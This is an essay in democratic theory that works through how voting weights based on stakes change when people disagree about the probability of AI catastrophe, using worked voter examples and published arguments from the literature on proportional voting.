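# Stakes-weighted influence when people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe

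## How a probability of catastrophe becomes a share of influence

Stakes-weighted voting is a proposal from democratic theory that people should have more influence over a decision the more they stand to gain or lose from it. This is fairly easy to apply when people agree on what a decision will do, but hard to apply to advanced artificial intelligence. The largest potential loss is human extinction or something comparable (a "catastrophe"), which may never happen, and people disagree enormously about how likely it is.

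A developer is deciding whether to proceed with a more capable AI system or hold back. Ben thinks proceeding adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while Ana thinks it adds 50%. Published estimates range from near zero to near certainty, so neither view is eccentric. Ana seems to have far more at stake than Ben, and so should have more influence if influence should follow stakes, but only if we measure her stake using her own estimate. If we used Ben's estimate or an expert's, her stake would be different, and her share of influence might be too.

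### Who gets a say

Stakes-weighted influence starts from the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle to Justinian's law code, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 rated it the best general principle of inclusion anyone was likely to find. To show where it could lead, Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because of how those elections affect his country.

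Fung and Gray take their example from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, so under the principle everyone on Earth should have a say. An AI system that could kill everyone looks similar, except that it may well kill nobody, whereas the sulfur is sure to change the climate.

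That difference matters because, as the political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007, the principle is incoherent if it gives a say to the people whom a decision actually affects. Whom the decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) illustrates the problem with two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. On the actual-effects reading, A alone has a right to vote if the first option wins, and B alone if the second wins, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. The same problem arises in the AI case. If the developer holds back, the system kills nobody, and the risk of catastrophe turns out to have given Ana no claim to a say. If the developer proceeds and the worst happens, everyone turns out to have had a claim, but by then it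 is too late to use it.

*How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi 2016) describes Goodin's alternative, which is to include anyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might possibly affect. Goodin accepted that virtually everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on virtually everything. The only restriction he found convincing was to replace "possibly" with "probably", and he thought even this would leave a very large electorate. For readers who find that wildly impractical, he offered two fallbacks. The first is a limited world government that hears appeals from people whose interests foreign states affect. Failing that, international law would oblige those states to pay compensation. Compensation would not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. More recently, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024),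 Goodin listed certainty, along with frequency, range and depth, among the features of people's interactions that justify giving them a vote together.

The choice between "possibly" and "probably" determines whether the size of the risk affects who gets a vote. Ana and Ben both regard catastrophe as possible, so on the wider reading they agree that everyone belongs in the electorate. On the narrower reading, Ben could deny that the risk of catastrophe entitles anyone to a vote, because most people wouldn't call a one-in-a-thousand chance probable. He would then have to justify including people on other grounds, such as lost jobs or new medicines.

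### From a say to a share

A right to a say in a decision does not determine how much say a person should have. Fung and Gray describe two options. Everyone affected beyond some threshold could get an equal vote, or each person's influence could be proportional to how much the decision affects them. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue for the second option. They state their proportionality principle as follows: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes."

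A person's stake in a decision is how much the choice between options affects their interests, whether for better or worse. Interests mean human flourishing, not just money, and strong feelings about an issue do not by themselves give anyone extra power. People with no stake get no vote. One person, one vote is the special case in which stakes are roughly equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is reasonable to assume roughly equal stakes in a national election, but not when a whole nation votes on the affairs of a single town.

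One of the three grounds they offer is equal respect. People usually infer equal votes from equal respect, which assumes that everyone has equal stakes. When stakes differ widely, equal votes let people who barely care about the outcome overrule people whose lives depend on it, and it is hard to see how that respects everyone equally.

Autonomy is another ground for weighting influence by stakes. Most people accept that a person should decide alone on matters that concern only her. By extension, the more a shared decision concerns her, the more power she should have over it. *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) gives an example in which three people face three decisions. Each person has a large interest in a yes on a different decision and a slight interest in a no on the other two. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but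 if votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass and each person gets her way on the decision that matters most to her.

The remaining ground is that proportional votes lead to better outcomes, and here Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) stand for how well person i's interests fare under option x. Let f be a concave function, which means that a given improvement counts for less the better off a person already is. Adding up f(Iᵢ(x)) over everybody gives a "prioritarian" measure of social good, one that counts everyone's interests but gives some priority to the worse off. Now put two options, x and y, to the vote, and give person i's vote a weight of

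|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

which is the size of her priority-adjusted gain or loss. If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority picks the option with the higher total.

Option x wins when the people who gain from it have more combined weight than the people who lose. Each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, so x wins exactly when total gains exceed total losses, which means that total welfare is higher under x. Suppose a new road would benefit two residents by 1 unit each and harm a third by 5. The road would win two to one if each resident had one vote, but it loses five to two under the weighted vote.

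It also follows that weighted majorities of this kind cannot go in circles, as simple majorities do when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because every vote between two options follows the same numerical ranking. However, someone has to recalculate the weights for each pair of options, since a person may care a great deal about the choice between A and B and hardly at all about the choice between B and C.

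Weight is also not quite the same as power, since a voter with one vote can never change the result when three others have two votes each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore apply proportionality to weights, and note that the difference hardly matters in a large electorate.

One objection is that if officials know everyone's stakes this precisely, they already know the best option and don't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that a stake gives the size of an interest but not its direction. A town council can know that a road matters most to the people along its route without knowing whether those people want it, and the vote provides that information. This reply works well for roads, but it needs to be re-examined for AI because a probability of catastrophe affects both the size and the direction of an interest.

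### Where the probability comes in

The theorem assumes we know how people fare under each option, but nobody knows how Ana and Ben will fare if the developer proceeds. The standard way to measure an uncertain loss is to multiply it by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 years of life counts as a loss of 4 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, let f be a straight line, so that a year counts the same for everyone. This also fits Angell and Huseby's view that weights should depend only on how much a decision affects people, not on how well off they are.

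Extinction looks like the clearest case of equal stakes, because everyone alive would lose the rest of their life. The stakes aren't exactly equal, since a 20-year-old would lose more years than an 85-year-old. Children and future generations also have interests at stake and cannot vote, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the job of representing them over the whole electorate, which gives no voter more influence than any other. So a supporter of proportionality could reasonably conclude that one person, one vote is about right for extinction.

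That conclusion rests on the loss people would suffer *if* the catastrophe happened. A person's stake in the decision is that loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose N people would each lose L, and the same probability p is used for everyone. Each person's share of the total weight is then pL ÷ (N × pL), or 1/N. The probability cancels, so the shares are the same whether p is 0.1% or 50%.

When each person's stake is calculated from their own probability of catastrophe, the probabilities don't cancel. If Ana and Ben each have 40 years left to live, and we ignore for now any good the system might do, Ben's expected loss is 0.04 years, or about two weeks, and Ana's is 20 years. Her vote would weigh 500 times as much as his, even though the same catastrophe would kill them both on the same day. Differences in age could not produce nearly so large a gap.

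Leaving out the benefits makes Ana's advantage look more secure than it is, because a stake is the whole difference between two options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the sum with benefits included. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, purely from the standpoint of people now alive. Without it they have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With p as the probability that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

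(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

Under that formula, the order reverses and Ben has the larger stake. He expects to gain about 1,359 years from a launch and Ana expects to gain 660, so both should vote to launch, and Ben's vote weighs about twice as much as hers. Bostrom also considers a much more modest case in which success adds only 20 years, for a life expectancy of 60. Ben then expects to gain almost 20 years from a launch. Ana expects to live 30 years (half of 60) with a launch and 40 without one, so she expects to lose 10. The two should therefore vote on opposite sides, and Ben's vote still weighs about twice as much as Ana's.

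These figures depend heavily on assumptions about the benefits, and few people will accept all of Bostrom's. But they show that weighting by people's own estimates doesn't necessarily favour whoever is most afraid.

### Three rules for choosing the number

Someone who wants to weight votes by stakes therefore has to decide whose probability to use. There are three main candidates.

Under the **own-estimate rule**, whoever runs the vote calculates each person's stake from that person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which is 50% for Ana and 0.1% for Ben.

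Under the **expert-estimate rule**, everyone's stake is calculated using a single probability supplied by experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, reports estimates from 272 experts surveyed by the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective mitigations, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. According to the paper, biases may have inflated some of these judgments. To apply the rule, someone would also have to turn the figures for the 24 separate risks into one probability of catastrophe for a single decision.

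Under the **neutral-estimate rule**, everyone's stake is calculated from a probability, or a range of probabilities, chosen to avoid siding with any party to the dispute. For Ana and Ben, the obvious choice is an average of their figures, but the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 50% is about 25%. The geometric average is about 2.2%, which is about 22 times Ben's figure, just as Ana's figure is about 22 times the average. Using the whole range from 0.1% to 50% avoids picking a single probability, but it gives each person a range of stakes instead of one.

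The expert-estimate rule and the neutral-estimate rule both yield a common estimate, which is one probability (or one range) that applies to everybody. The proportionality principle alone does not pick between the three rules. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist that stakes are about a person's interests and not only their state of mind, which seems to count against using Ana's private estimate. They also refuse to give experts extra votes, because they think knowledge gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. The expert-estimate rule gives experts no extra votes, but it lets them set the scale officials use to weigh everyone else's, which is a good deal of power on a question like this one. Lagerspetz makes a more basic objection, that weighted voting presupposes agreement on the size of a decision's effects, when people often disagree about exactly that.

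### Admission, weight and direction

A probability can determine who has a say, how much weight each person's vote gets, and which way each person votes. Goodin's "probably" concerns who has a say. The own-estimate, expert-estimate and neutral-estimate rules concern how much weight each vote gets. As for which way people vote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing objectionable in letting people act on their own beliefs when those beliefs conflict but are reasonably informed.

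A society could use one probability to decide who gets a vote and another to set the weights, while voters rely on their own. For example, it might include everyone the decision might affect, set the weights by an expert estimate, and let people vote as they see fit. Each of these choices seems sensible, but the theorem's conclusion can fail when they are combined.

Suppose three of five voters agree with Ben and two agree with Ana, and each gets 40 years of life from holding back or 60 from a successful launch, as in Bostrom's modest case. If the official estimate of the risk is 40%, a launch gives everyone an expected 36 years, 4 fewer than holding back, so every vote gets a weight of 4. The three who agree with Ben think the risk is tiny and vote to launch, while the two who agree with Ana vote against. The launch wins by 12 to 8, although by the official estimate it makes all five voters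 worse off.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that people vote in their own interests, and by the official estimate three of the five didn't. Its guarantee holds only if the weights and the votes are based on the same probability.

There are two ways to make each person's weight and vote consistent. Officials could require people to use the common estimate when deciding how to vote as well. But officials would then already have worked out whether a launch is good or bad for each voter, and they would learn little from the vote except how people value the outcomes, such as whether someone wants to live to 1,400 at all. The own-estimate rule avoids this problem by basing each person's weight and vote on the same belief. However, it adds together figures that rest on different beliefs. In the modest case, it sets Ben's gain of almost 20 years against Ana's loss of 10, and no single probability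 of catastrophe makes both figures correct. A supporter of the rule still needs to explain what the winning total measures.

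## A worked calculation of how each estimate shifts influence

An example with 100 voters shows what the winning total measures under the own-estimate rule and when the choice between the three rules changes the outcome of a vote.

### One hundred voters

Suppose 100 people vote on whether the developer should proceed. Proceeding gives each of them an expected gain of b = 1 year of life, perhaps through better medicine, and a probability p of a catastrophe in which they lose L = 40 years. The net effect on each person is

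b − pL

and the person's stake is the size of that number, whether it is positive or negative.

Sixty of the voters agree with Ben that the risk is 0.1%, thirty think it is 5%, and ten agree with Ana that it is 50%. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and describe a population in which most people are calm and a few are very worried. The formula counts the extra year in full, although people would enjoy it only if they survived. Allowing for that would raise Ana's expected net loss only from 19 years to 19.5.

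Under the own-estimate rule, the weights come out as follows.

| Voters | Risk they believe in | Net effect, in years | Vote | Weight of the group | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | +0.96 | Proceed | 57.6 | 21% |
| 30 | 5% | −1 | Hold back | 30 | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | −19 | Hold back | 190 | 68% |

Holding back wins by 220 to 57.6. Each person who agrees with Ana has about 20 times the weight of a person who agrees with Ben, and those ten could win without the thirty. The thirty believe in a risk 50 times as large as the sixty do, but have almost the same weight per person, because a stake depends on how far an estimate is from the break-even point, b/L. Here that point is 2.5%, and 0.1% is about as far below it as 5% is above it.

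When stakes are calculated from a common official estimate, the probability cancels, as before, so proceeding wins by 60 to 40 whether the estimate is 0.1% or 50%. The only exception is an estimate of exactly 2.5%, which makes every stake zero and leaves nobody with a vote.

So as long as everyone stands to gain and lose the same amounts, the outcome depends on whether officials use a common estimate. It hardly matters how high that estimate is, or whether it comes from experts or from a neutral procedure.

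### The mean against the median

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let pᵢ stand for the probability that person i believes. Someone for whom b − pᵢL is positive votes to proceed, with a weight of b − pᵢL. Someone for whom it is negative votes to hold back, with a weight of pᵢL − b. Subtracting the total weight against proceeding from the total weight in favour therefore gives the sum of b − pᵢL over all n voters. If p̄ is the mean of their probabilities, that sum equals

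n(b − p̄L)

which is positive exactly when p̄ is below b/L. Own-estimate weighting thus decides by the mean of everyone's probabilities. In the example the mean is 6.56%, well above the threshold of 2.5%, so holding back wins.

With equal votes, proceeding wins when more than half of the voters put the risk below b/L, or equivalently, when the median estimate is below b/L. The median here is 0.1%.

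The winning total is therefore the amount the whole group would gain or lose if the mean probability were the true one. In Bostrom's modest case, Ben's gain and Ana's loss add up to a gain of about 10 years, which is what the two would gain together if the risk were 25%, the ordinary average of their estimates.

The own-estimate rule leads to the same decision officials would reach if they took the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities and acted on it without a vote, even though the rule seems to respect each person's view by leaving it alone. Anyone who adopts the rule has therefore chosen a formula for pooling probabilities, perhaps without meaning to. A different formula can change the decision. The geometric mean of the hundred estimates is about 0.6%, which is below the threshold and would favour proceeding.

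A few extreme values can move a mean a long way. If 95 people agreed with Ben and only five agreed with Ana, the five would still win, with a total weight of 95 against 91.2. Three people who were certain of catastrophe could outvote 97 who agreed with Ben. Nobody on the other side can have comparable influence, because a person who thinks there is no risk has a weight of b, or 1, while a person who is certain of catastrophe has a weight of L − b, or 39. This imbalance exists because the gain, b, is small, and it would reverse if b were large. With b = 30, the most confident optimist would have a weight of 30 and the most confident pessimist a weight of 10.

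*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on authorization and coordination among many agents, argues that the designer of a procedure has to declare the stakes as inputs and should test whether the result holds at other plausible scales. The result here holds for a wide range of gains besides one year. Equal votes favour proceeding once the gain exceeds 0.04 years, or about two weeks, but own-estimate weighting favours it only once the gain exceeds 2.6 years, so the two methods disagree for any gain in between. At a gain of 2.5 years, even the thirty who believe in a 5% risk would vote to proceed, yet under own-estimate weighting the ten who agree with Ana would still outweigh the other 90, by 175 to 162.6.

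When L differs between people, own-estimate weighting compares everyone's total gains with their total expected losses, so each person's probability counts in proportion to the years that person could lose. An estimate from someone with 60 years left has six times the effect of one from someone with ten years left, even if the older person knows far more about AI.

### When some people have more to gain

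So far everyone has had the same gain, which is why the common estimate looked harmless. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 people have a serious illness that the new system might help cure, so their expected gain is 5 years, while the other 90 still expect to gain 1. Everyone would still lose 40 years in a catastrophe. The ten patients' influence now depends heavily on the level of the common estimate.

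| Common estimate | Patient's stake | Healthy person's stake | Ratio | Patients' share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.96 | 0.96 | 5.2 to 1 | 36% |
| 2.5% | 4 | 0 | none | 100% |
| 5% | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 7.5% | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 10% |
| 12.5% | 0 | 4 | 0 to 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 15 | 19 | 0.8 to 1 | 8% |

A low estimate gives the patients more weight, because the gain is then nearly all that is at stake and theirs is five times as large. At a high estimate, the expected loss far exceeds the gain for both groups. The patients' larger gain reduces their net loss, so they get slightly less weight than everyone else.

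The results in the middle of the table are harder to defend. The patients have all the power at 2.5% and none at 12.5%, and two panels of experts could easily differ by that much. Their disagreement about the behaviour of an AI system would determine whether sick people or healthy people make the decision.

Perversely, a lower official estimate of the risk can stop the launch when a higher one would let it go ahead. Suppose the ten patients are also the ten people who agree with Ana. By their own estimate they would gain 5 years and lose 20, so they vote to hold back. With an official estimate of 0.1%, each patient's vote weighs 4.96, and holding back wins by 78.4 to 57.6. With an official estimate of 50%, each patient's vote weighs less than a healthy person's, and proceeding wins by 1,140 to 720. This happens because the official estimate affects how much the votes weigh but not how people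 cast them.

A neutral estimate is therefore hard to find once gains differ. In this example, an estimate of 7.5% gives patients and healthy people equal weight, but only because the gains are 5 and 1. A different illness or a better cure would change that figure. Someone who picked 7.5% for this reason would be choosing a probability for its effect on the vote, when the probability was supposed to determine how much influence people have.

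### A stake that reveals the vote

These oddities have a common source, which is also a problem for a reply by Brighouse and Fleurbaey. They argue that a vote is still needed when officials know everyone's stakes, because stakes measure "the intensity but not the direction of individual interests".

The reply works only if officials can judge the size of a stake without working out its direction. With a road, they can use each house's distance from the planned route. The same is true of some decisions about AI, such as where to build a data centre.

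The vote on whether to proceed has no counterpart to distance, because officials find the size of a stake by subtracting pL from b, which also gives them its sign. If they put the risk at 5%, they find a net effect of −1 for each healthy person and +3 for each patient. From these figures they can work out how much weight each person should have. But they can also work out what is in each person's interest and that the group would lose 60 years on balance by proceeding, so a vote could only confirm this result or give a wrong one.

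Officials who are unsure of the sign of a person's stake are unlikely to know its size. Suppose the person's expected loss is 2 years. A stake of 1 then means a gain of either 1 year or 3, so to know the size but not the sign, officials would need evidence that the gain was one of these two figures and not, say, 2 years. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that. More realistically, they would know that the gain was somewhere between 1 and 3 years, in which case the stake could be anything from 0 to 1.

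The own-estimate rule has the same problem in another form. Once Ana declares a probability of 50%, officials can work out both her weight and her vote, so her ballot adds no information. The vote becomes a survey of probabilities, in which people have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Two ways to repair the measure

One repair is to add the expected loss to the gain instead of subtracting it, which gives a stake of

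b + pL

This measures a person's total stake in the decision by adding the years they would gain to the years they would expect to lose. The total is 3 for someone who would gain 1 year and expect to lose 2, and also for someone who would gain 2 and expect to lose 1, so it doesn't show which option is better for them. It stays above zero at the break-even point, so the patients never lose their votes. The common estimate still affects a patient's weight relative to a healthy person's, but gradually. The ratio is now 4.8 to 1 at an estimate of 0.1%, 2.3 to 1 at 5% and 1.2 to 1 at 50%.

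The repair helps the own-estimate rule less. The weights become 1.04 for each of the sixty, 3 for each of the thirty and 21 for each of the ten. Those who agree with Ana still hold 58% of the total weight.

It also works only if officials can judge how exposed people are without calculating the gain and the expected loss separately. If they have both figures, they can subtract one from the other, which returns them to the original problem. *The Axiom of Consent* suggests reporting stakes as several numbers when no common scale fits them. That would be more candid here, but somebody would still have to combine the numbers into one weight.

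The more serious problem is that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem no longer applies, since it requires each weight to equal the person's net gain or loss. Suppose two voters both accept a risk of 5%, which gives each an expected loss of 2 years. One would gain 2.5 years from proceeding, for a net gain of 0.5. The other would gain only 0.5, for a net loss of 1.5. Under the repaired measure their votes weigh 4.5 and 2.5, so proceeding wins, although it leaves them a year worse off in total. The first voter's gain and loss are both large but nearly cancel, and the repaired measure doesn't account for this.

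Another repair gives each voter two weights, one for a vote in favour and one for a vote against. Barberà and Jackson derived it in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006) for unions of countries, such as the European Union, in which one representative per country votes for either a change or the status quo. Their rule aims for the highest total expected welfare that can be achieved using only the votes. It weights a country's vote for change by how much its citizens can expect to gain from the change, given that their representative voted for it. It weights a vote for the status quo by how much they can expect to lose from the change, given that their representative voted against it. They prove that no other rule using only the votes does better, except in how it breaks ties, provided that preferences in different countries are independent.

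The two weights can be very different. A country might vote for change on many minor matters but oppose it only when it would be ruinous. Its vote against should then weigh more than its vote in favour, and might outweigh all the other countries' votes combined.

This solves the size-and-sign problem when the uncertainty is about what people stand to gain. Suppose officials put the risk at 5% and know that ten of the 100 voters are ill, but don't know which ten. If everyone accepts that figure, only the patients will vote to proceed, because each of them gains 3 years on balance, while each healthy voter would lose 1 year and will vote to hold back. So before anyone votes, officials can give each vote to proceed a weight of 3 and each vote to hold back a weight of 1. Holding back wins by 90 to 30, which is the right answer at a risk of 5%, and nobody has to disclose an illness.

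It doesn't help when the disagreement is about the probability itself. Suppose, as in the original example, that everyone would gain 1 year and the official estimate is 5%. Officials can now infer from a vote to proceed that the voter thinks the risk is low, but not how the voter would actually fare. By the official estimate, every voter loses a year on balance, so the formula counts each ballot as one unit against proceeding, whichever way it was cast, and the vote is pointless.

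Officials could instead base the two weights on what people believe. Those who vote to proceed have an average stake of 0.96, and those who vote to hold back have an average stake of 5.5. With these weights, the result is again 220 to 57.6. But Ana's ballot now counts for no more than the ballot of someone who believes in a 5% risk, and nobody has to state a probability on the ballot. This is equivalent to requiring about 85% of voters to support proceeding, and a supermajority requirement is much more familiar than personal voting weights. Barberà and Jackson likewise trace the right threshold for change to how much more intensely people favour the status quo. But the 85% figure depends entirely on the beliefs people held when officials measured them, and would need revising as those beliefs changed.

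### How accurate the stakes have to be

Nobody will ever know people's stakes exactly, but a defender of stakes-weighting might say that a rough idea is enough. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, prove a result that seems to support this. They judge a voting rule by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the total welfare the best option would produce to the total welfare the winning option produces, so a perfect rule has a distortion of 1.

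Flanigan and colleagues' main example is a dispute over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose 10% of residents are renters who might lose their homes, and new housing is worth 100 units of welfare to each of them. The other 90% are homeowners who would each be better off by 1 unit if the city rejected the plan. With equal votes the plan loses by nine to one, even though it would produce about 11 times as much welfare as rejecting it. This ratio, called the distortion, could be larger with different numbers, and it has no upper limit if the vote doesn't take stakes into account. With two options and exact stakes, a weighted vote always picks the better one. With more options, such as proceeding, waiting a year or stopping for good, some loss is unavoidable. But if people vote for their favourite option, and each vote is weighted by the difference in value to that person between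 their best and worst options, they show that the distortion is never greater than the number of options.

They then allow for mistakes in estimating stakes. If officials overestimate people's stakes by factors between 1 and δ, the distortion is at most δ times what it would have been with exact stakes. The proof uses the fact that overestimating a person's stake by a factor of 3 has the same effect on the vote as tripling that person's welfare from every option. The election is therefore equivalent to one with exact stakes for a population with this scaled-up welfare, whose total welfare differs from the real total by a factor of at most δ. The theorem also covers underestimates, because only relative weights matter.

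In the Cambridge example, officials could overestimate the homeowners' stakes 11-fold and the plan would still pass, by 1,000 to 990. With a 12-fold overestimate it would fail, and the city would get about an eleventh of the welfare it could have had, which is just above the theorem's minimum of a twelfth. The theorem is good news for a case like this, since most people could tell that a renter facing eviction has more at stake than a homeowner who might lose a view.

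It helps much less with AI because, like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, it assumes that people vote in their own interests. It allows for mistakes about the size of a stake but not about its direction. Suppose the true risk is 5%, so proceeding makes all 100 voters in the original example worse off by a year. Any common estimate other than 2.5% gives them equal weights, which are exactly right, and δ is 1. Proceeding still wins by 60 to 40, because 60 people are wrong about which option is better for them. If the worse option counts as zero for each voter, as in the Cambridge example, the winner produces no welfare and the distortion is infinite.

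An error in the probability can also cause a far larger error in the size of people's stakes. In the example of the ten patients, if the true risk is 5% but officials use 2.6%, their estimate is wrong by a factor of about two, which would count as close agreement in this field. But they would calculate a healthy person's stake as 0.04 instead of 1, and a patient's as 3.96 instead of 3, so the ratio between the two stakes would be wrong by a factor of 33. That error grows without limit as the officials' estimate approaches the break-even point.

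The repaired measure, b + pL, doesn't have this weakness, because doubling p can at most double it. The theorem also bounds the harm the repair can do when people vote in their true interests, because b + pL overestimates the net stake. For the two voters with gains of 2.5 and 0.5 years, it overestimates the first person's stake 9-fold and the second's by a factor of 1.7, so δ is 5.4, while the actual distortion is 3. However, the bound rises steeply for anyone whose gain and expected loss nearly cancel, and such people may be common when a decision is difficult.

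Flanigan and colleagues also propose a method for cases where officials can't estimate stakes at all, or where the public wouldn't accept officials handing out unequal votes. It holds several votes together and lets each person decide how much weight to put on each one. The squares of a person's weights can add up to no more than 1. If people vote honestly and believe that their chance of swaying a result rises in proportion to the weight they put on it, their best strategy is to weight each vote in proportion to their stakes in it.

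This could help in cases like Angell and Huseby's, in which everyone loses the vote that matters most to them. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) gives a similar example, in which three equal factions of a pub's customers vote on televised sport, an entrance fee and smoking. Suppose each faction cares ten times as much about its own question as about either of the others, and people divide their weight as Flanigan and colleagues propose. Each person then puts 0.99 on their faction's question and about 0.1 on each of the others, so all three factions get what they most want.

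With the 100 voters, this method gives a different result from the own-estimate rule, even though everyone still acts on their own beliefs. Suppose the ballot includes a second decision in which each person has a stake of 1. Someone who agrees with Ben puts a weight of 0.69 on the AI vote, someone who thinks the risk is 5% puts 0.71, and Ana puts 0.999, almost her entire weight. She now has 1.4 times Ben's influence instead of 20 times, and proceeding wins by 41.6 to 31.2. Her weight can't exceed 1, however certain she is of catastrophe.

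Whether that is a merit or a defect depends on whether Ana is right. If she is, the method badly understates everyone's stake, including hers. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens when some people have much more at stake in total than others, and they recommend choosing the set of decisions so that people's total stakes are roughly equal. For instance, a city could pair a vote on public transport with a vote on where to fix potholes, so that people without cars and people with cars each have one decision that matters a lot to them. To do the same for Ben and Ana, the city would need a second decision in which Ben has about 19 years of life at stake and Ana has very little.

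## What democratic theory says about whose estimate should count

The calculations show how much influence Ana and Ben get under each rule. Whether either of them could fairly complain about it depends on why people should have influence in proportion to their stakes. Democratic theorists give several reasons, and not all of these reasons support using the same probability estimate.

### Voting on a belief and being weighted by it

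The best case for the own-estimate rule comes from autonomy. Angell and Huseby hold that people should author their own lives and, when a decision has to be collective, co-author it. People who run their own lives act on their own beliefs. A patient who thinks an operation is too dangerous may refuse it even if the surgeon puts the risk much lower. If Ana co-authors a decision about AI in the same sense, it seems wrong for an official to replace her 50% estimate with somebody else's before working out how much she has at stake.

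Angell and Huseby don't draw this conclusion. They take no position on whether a decision must actually affect a person's interests to give her a vote, or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. But a supporter of the own-estimate rule could borrow their objection to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose voting weights give priority to the worse off and so depend on a particular view of distributive justice. They object that people disagree about justice, and a society that builds one view of it into the weights settles the question without asking them. Even people who share that view lose the chance to take part in choosing it. The objection seems to apply equally well when people disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

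In the operation example, though, the patient has complete control over whether to have the operation, and she would still have that control if she thought the risk was one in a thousand. Her belief affects what she chooses but not how much authority she has. The example therefore supports letting Ana vote as she thinks best, which she can do whatever estimate officials use for the weights, but it doesn't support giving her vote more weight because of what she thinks.

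Brighouse and Fleurbaey's remark that people may vote on conflicting beliefs, if all of those beliefs are reasonably informed, also does not by itself justify the own-estimate rule. Someone who votes on a mistaken belief still has only one vote, but under the own-estimate rule that belief can increase her weight and so reduce other people's influence. If the 100 voters have equal votes, Ben has 1% of the total whatever Ana believes. Under the own-estimate rule, his share falls to about a third of 1% and hers rises to almost 7%. Ben could reasonably ask why he should lose two-thirds of his influence because Ana holds a belief he thinks is false.

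Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny extra power to strong feelings. A conviction that catastrophe is likely isn't quite a feeling of that kind, because it is a claim about the world and can be right or wrong. But this makes the own-estimate rule harder to defend, because if Ana's estimate is wrong, the 20 years she expects to lose are a mistaken measure of her interests.

Angell and Huseby criticize giving extra votes to the worse off, because a voter's mistake can then increase his influence. In their example, a badly-off voter with a mistaken idea of justice uses his extra votes to help elect a president who shares it. Her policies make him worse off, which entitles him to still more votes, and these help to re-elect her. The own-estimate rule has a similar weakness, because once someone's estimate is above the break-even point, their vote gains weight the more they exaggerate the risk.

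A defender of the rule could reply that we should rely on a person's own report for some facts about her stake. Angell and Huseby measure a stake by how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to her, and how much the decision affects them. Ana is the best judge of how much another 20 years would matter to her, which gives her authority over the size of her loss but not over its probability.

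Ana's belief can also harm her directly. If the developer proceeds, she may spend years in dread and decide not to have children, which is a loss even if the system turns out to be safe. Suppose dread makes each of the next ten years worth a tenth less to her. She then loses the equivalent of one year, which belongs in her stake under all three rules. But that is less than the 20 years the own-estimate rule would count.

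Another reply is to let people put more weight on one vote only if they give up influence over others, as Flanigan and colleagues' method does. Angell and Huseby report that Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a version of this in 2014, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. This largely answers Ben's complaint, because the extra weight on a frightened person's vote comes out of her own total.

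Angell and Huseby object that the purpose of a vote is to give people some control over their lives, and that equalising voting power for its own sake neglects this purpose. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and so acquires an interest in Australian border rules. Since France is the more powerful country, Albert already has more power over the world, so equalising power would require giving him less say than Brita in Australia, even though the rules affect them equally. The objection is strong against equalising power across the world. It is weaker against a budget that covers a set of decisions within one electorate, where everyone's vote influences the same government.

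### Risk according to the facts, the evidence and a person's beliefs

People disagree about whose estimate to use partly because "the risk to Ana" can mean several things. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in distinguishing what someone may do given all the facts from what they may do given the evidence they have. Her subject is everyday risks to other people, such as those from driving or walking a large dog. The distinction also applies to stakes, where it helps to add a third category for what a person believes, whether or not the evidence supports it.

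If all the facts were known, little risk would remain, since the system would either kill everyone or not. Each of the 100 voters would either gain a net 1 year or lose a net 39. Their stakes would be equal in both cases, so equal votes would be right. But nobody can know how large those stakes are until afterwards.

Risk also depends on the facts if it is defined by long-run frequencies. Burri imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and these walks cause 365 serious accidents. An hour's walk then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, even if nobody has collected the figures. There is no comparable track record for AI systems that could end the world, so this approach gives no number for Ana.

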